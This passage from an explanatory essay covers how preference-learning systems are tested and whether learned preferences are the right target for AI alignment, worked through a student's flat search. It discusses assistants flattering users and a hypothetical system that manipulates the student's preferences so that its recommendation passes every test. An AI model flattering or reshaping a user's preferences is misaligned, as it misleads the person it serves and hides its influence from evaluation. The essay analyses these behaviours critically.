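| Problem | Bayesian questions did better | Little or no advantage, or worse |
|---|---|---|
| The person's weights change once | Five features, especially with an early change | Ten features and a late or drastic change |
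| The model has the wrong form | Few interactions between features, or few missing features | Many of either, or if-then rules over a few features |
| Answers are noisy | Mistakes happen mostly on close calls | The weights themselves vary from question to question |

The other active method coped less well with noise and with changes of mind.

The example of the flats shows why a change of mind does so much damage. Suppose the student at first needs only an unfurnished flat (H1) and picks o3 over o7 three times. As in the example of the rent limit, those answers favour H1 over H3 by about 6,400 to 1. Then she visits a friend who lives far out, and decides that she needs to be near the university as well. Each time she now picks o7 over o3, the odds shift towards H3 by a factor of only 8, so she has to do it five times before H3 is ahead. An active learner is unlikely to ask her that often,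 because it already gives H1 a probability close to 1 and so calculates that another question about distance would provide almost no information. A learner that chose its questions at random would at least ask about distance now and then.

These results all come from simulations, which also show that active learning works despite ordinary mistakes. The system should probably keep choosing its questions carefully but reserve a few for repeats and random pairs, to detect when its earlier conclusions no longer hold.

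### Predicting choices the system hasn't seen

The usual test of a preference model is to hide some of a person's choices during training and count how many of them the model predicts correctly. This can reveal that a model has memorised coincidences in the training data. For example, if the model has learned that the student likes flats on even-numbered streets, it will soon make wrong predictions about new adverts.

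The score is hard to interpret unless we know how consistent the person is. If a student gives her usual answer 85% of the time, a model that knows all her usual answers will still score only about 85%. An accuracy of 80% is close to the best possible for her, but it would be poor for a student who always gives the same answer. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, individual models had error rates about 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. Some of that gap comes from the people's inconsistency rather than from flaws in the models. A small test adds further uncertainty. If the model gets 16 of 20 choices right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

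A larger problem is that hidden choices usually come from the same source as the training data. For example, if o4 was always on the market, a perfect score can't separate H2 from H3, just as her past rentals couldn't. A model that mistakenly infers a taste for apartments will also pass as long as most of the unfurnished flats in the data are apartments. Deliberately unusual test cases would help, such as an unfurnished studio next to a furnished apartment at the same rent.

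### Asking again some weeks later

Repeating old questions shows whether an answer lasts and gives the consistency figure that the first test needs. Repeating each question both within a session and between sessions can start to separate noise from change. Suppose the student picks o3 over o6 twice today, and o6 over o3 twice next month. If her preference hadn't changed and she departed from her usual answer 15% of the time, the chance of two matching answers followed by two opposite ones would be about 3%. A change of mind is the better explanation, and the system should ask what happened.

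The test has to keep people from recalling their earlier answers, so both kidney studies shuffled the presentation. Two weeks is also short, and people's preferences may well change more over a year.

People's answers can become outdated within two weeks. When Keswani, Cousins and colleagues trained models on one session and tested them on later ones, errors for the least stable group rose significantly with time in three of four comparisons. However, a model can predict a person's later answers correctly and still be wrong about what they want, because people can repeat the same mistake. For example, a student who wants an unfurnished home and believes that only apartments come unfurnished will ask for an apartment every month until somebody corrects her.

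### Changing a detail that shouldn't matter

A tester can also alter something irrelevant and see whether the result changes. Shuffling the adverts tests the student's choices in this way. If the system's recommendation changes when the same advert is set in a different typeface, the system is at fault. This test catches errors that held-out choices miss, such as those of the robot models that did much worse than chance once the background colours were swapped.

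Assistants that remember facts about their users especially need to be tested for whether those facts change answers they shouldn't. The tester can send the same request with and without a remembered fact and count how often the answer changes. If a student plays the trumpet, that is a good reason to change which flats the assistant recommends, but not how much notice it says she has to give her landlord.

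There is reason to expect failures, since the models in the PersonaMem-v2 benchmark often confused other people's preferences with the user's.

Flattery is a related misuse of what a person says about herself. If the student writes that o7 seems a bargain, the assistant learns something about her taste but not whether 800 francs is a fair rent for the area. To test for flattery, one can ask the assistant to assess the rent twice, once after she praises the flat and once after she complains about it, and compare the answers. The habit may come from training, since *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that trained models reward superficial features that people, if anything, slightly dislike.

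Somebody still has to decide which details are irrelevant, and that isn't always obvious. A new photograph of a flat could be decoration, or it could show for the first time that the bedroom has no window. A system can also ignore every irrelevant detail and still get the student's weights wrong.

### Letting the person correct the model

The most direct test is to show the person what the system has inferred. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, built a way to do this for models that nobody could otherwise read. Their system describes each option, such as a film, by 4,096 numbers from a language model. Twenty choices can't determine 4,096 weights, and the weights would mean nothing to the person if they could. The method replaces them with a few dimensions that have names:

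1. It samples pairs of options, and a language model writes reasons for choosing each one.
2. The language model groups the reasons into themes and turns the main ones into ten dimensions. For films, these include emotional depth, action and humour.
3. For each dimension, the language model judges which of two films has more of it. A Bradley–Terry model turns these judgements into a score for every film.
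4. A regression finds the combination of the 4,096 numbers that best reproduces each set of scores.
5. The system learns a person's weights on these ten dimensions only.

After each choice, the system can state in words what it would infer on the three dimensions where the two options differ most. One group of participants could keep or remove each statement. Another could move it along a scale from "skip" to "love". The system then picks the weights that make this total smallest:

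misfit with her choices + (λ ÷ 2) × (size of the weights)² + (μ ÷ 2) × (distance from the weights her edits imply)²

Here λ discourages large weights, and μ sets how strongly her edits count. In the flats example, if she chose o4 over o1, the system might produce the statements "you want it unfurnished", "you want to be near" and "you like higher rents". She would delete the last one at once, which would reveal the error without a string of comparisons.

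Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on 450 people judging everyday moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of choices the model predicted correctly.

| Change to the model | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding statements that people could keep or remove | +4.5 | −0.7 |
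| Adding statements that people could move along a scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

(The last two rows are gains over the named dimensions alone, and the −0.7 is not significant.)

Most of the improvement therefore came from restricting the model to sensible dimensions, before any edits. The advantage from the edits faded as the system saw more choices. These figures depend on settings that the researchers chose afterwards by cross-validation, because the live version had given the edits too much weight. A new domain would need a small pilot study to find the right settings.

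A person's approval of a model is weak evidence that it will predict what she does. People preferred the summaries that included their edits in all four comparisons. For films, the preference was clear even when they could only keep or remove statements, which hadn't improved prediction. Perhaps they just recognised their own words. People have also defended choices they never made and adopted a music recommender's account of their taste as their own.

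Someone can sincerely say that she wants to watch serious films and still pick a comedy every evening. A model that predicts the comedy is better at predicting her choices, but she may prefer to have a model that lists the serious films act for her. More data on what she watches won't settle which model is right.

People also can't correct what the system doesn't show them. If none of the ten dimensions concerns noise, the student has no statement about noise to edit, so the system should provide an empty box for adding one.

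### Are preferences the right target?

All four tests assume that a system should satisfy the preferences it has learned, as does much of the field. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 79% never defined values. The 82% figure is probably too high for the whole field, because they collected papers that cite four well-known works, at least three of which describe training models on human feedback. They also report that 53% treated values as unchanging, but the people classifying the papers agreed on that question only about half the time.

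A good argument for the usual approach is that it leaves the decision with the person. If a system overrules the student's wish for a cheap room because it has calculated that a shared flat would be better for her, it needs some authority other than her, and it's hard to say what that would be. The usual approach also doesn't require accepting her first answer. It can require that she know the options, give the same answers a month later and accept a plain summary of them before her preferences count as well elicited.

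*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) challenges this approach. As Smart and colleagues summarise it, the paper identifies three assumptions: that preferences adequately represent what people value, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that matching an AI system to preference data makes it safe. It calls for models of how people weigh and act on their values with limited time and reasoning power, and for systems that can reason about which preferences ought to count. A ranking of flats can't support such reasoning because it doesn't record why the student wants an unfurnished one, so it gives no guidance once she has sold her bed.

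A defender of preferences can reply that this only shows the ranking left too much out. A richer preference model could record that she wants an unfurnished flat only while she owns furniture. That seems right, but it concedes much of what the critics asked for, because a system can't learn her reasons, and which of her wishes depend on which, from pairs of options alone.

The objection about influence is harder to answer. Suppose o4 is no longer available and the student needs a flat that is both unfurnished and near (H3). The system talks her out of caring about distance, so that she now fits H1, and she rents o3 instead of o7. Her choice scores 3 points lower than o7 by her old preferences (−1 instead of 2), but 2 points higher by her new ones (−1 instead of −3). The system could still pass every test in this section. She would choose o3 again next month and agree with a summary that says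 distance doesn't matter to her.

According to Kanwal and Tran, Carroll and others found that existing methods implicitly favour a person's preferences at different times. Learning from demonstrations favours what she wanted before the system arrived, while training on her feedback favours what she thinks afterwards. Carroll and others also considered a cautious rule that allows only actions at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences she might have. Doing nothing always satisfies this rule, so following it would often mean doing nothing.

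Kanwal and Tran's alternative is to let a system pursue an estimate of the person's well-being within limits on how it may change her. It should not set her immediate wants against her longer-term commitments or make her factual beliefs less accurate. She should still endorse the result at the end. When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. They also limit its influence directly, by comparing her expected preferences with the system to those she would have had under some baseline, such as no system at all:

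sum of the differences over time ≤ B, and no single difference > δ

If the weight on being near would have stayed at 5 without the system but drops to 0 after one conversation, the difference is 5, and the conversation would not be allowed under a δ limit of 1. If the student stops needing an unfurnished flat because she has sold her bed, that weight would have changed without the system too, so the change doesn't add to the difference.

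The defender can reply that these limits are themselves preferences about how one is willing to be changed, and that a system can learn them by asking. The defender can also reply that the alternative depends on the same fallible evidence, since a system can estimate someone's well-being only from what she says and does. Kanwal and Tran accept that the estimate is imperfect. They also leave open the baseline, the sizes of B and δ, and how to measure a difference between preferences. They concede that a baseline of no intervention suits addiction badly, because helping may require changing what someone wants. Their requirement of later endorsement is also too weak on its own, because a student who has been persuaded will endorse the result, so the requirement can protect her only in combination with the limit on influence.

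The first reply doesn't quite succeed. A system that asks the student how much influence she will accept may already have influenced her answer, so somebody has to decide which of her answers counts, and asking her more questions can't settle that. But the critics haven't shown how to do without preferences either. For a flat search that lasts a fortnight, the two sides would build nearly the same system, and Kanwal and Tran themselves say that simpler models may be enough where influence is small and brief. They would disagree much more about an assistant that someone talks to every day for years. An easy precaution in that case is to record what the person says they want before the system has shown them anything, and let them compare it later with the system's current estimate of what they want.
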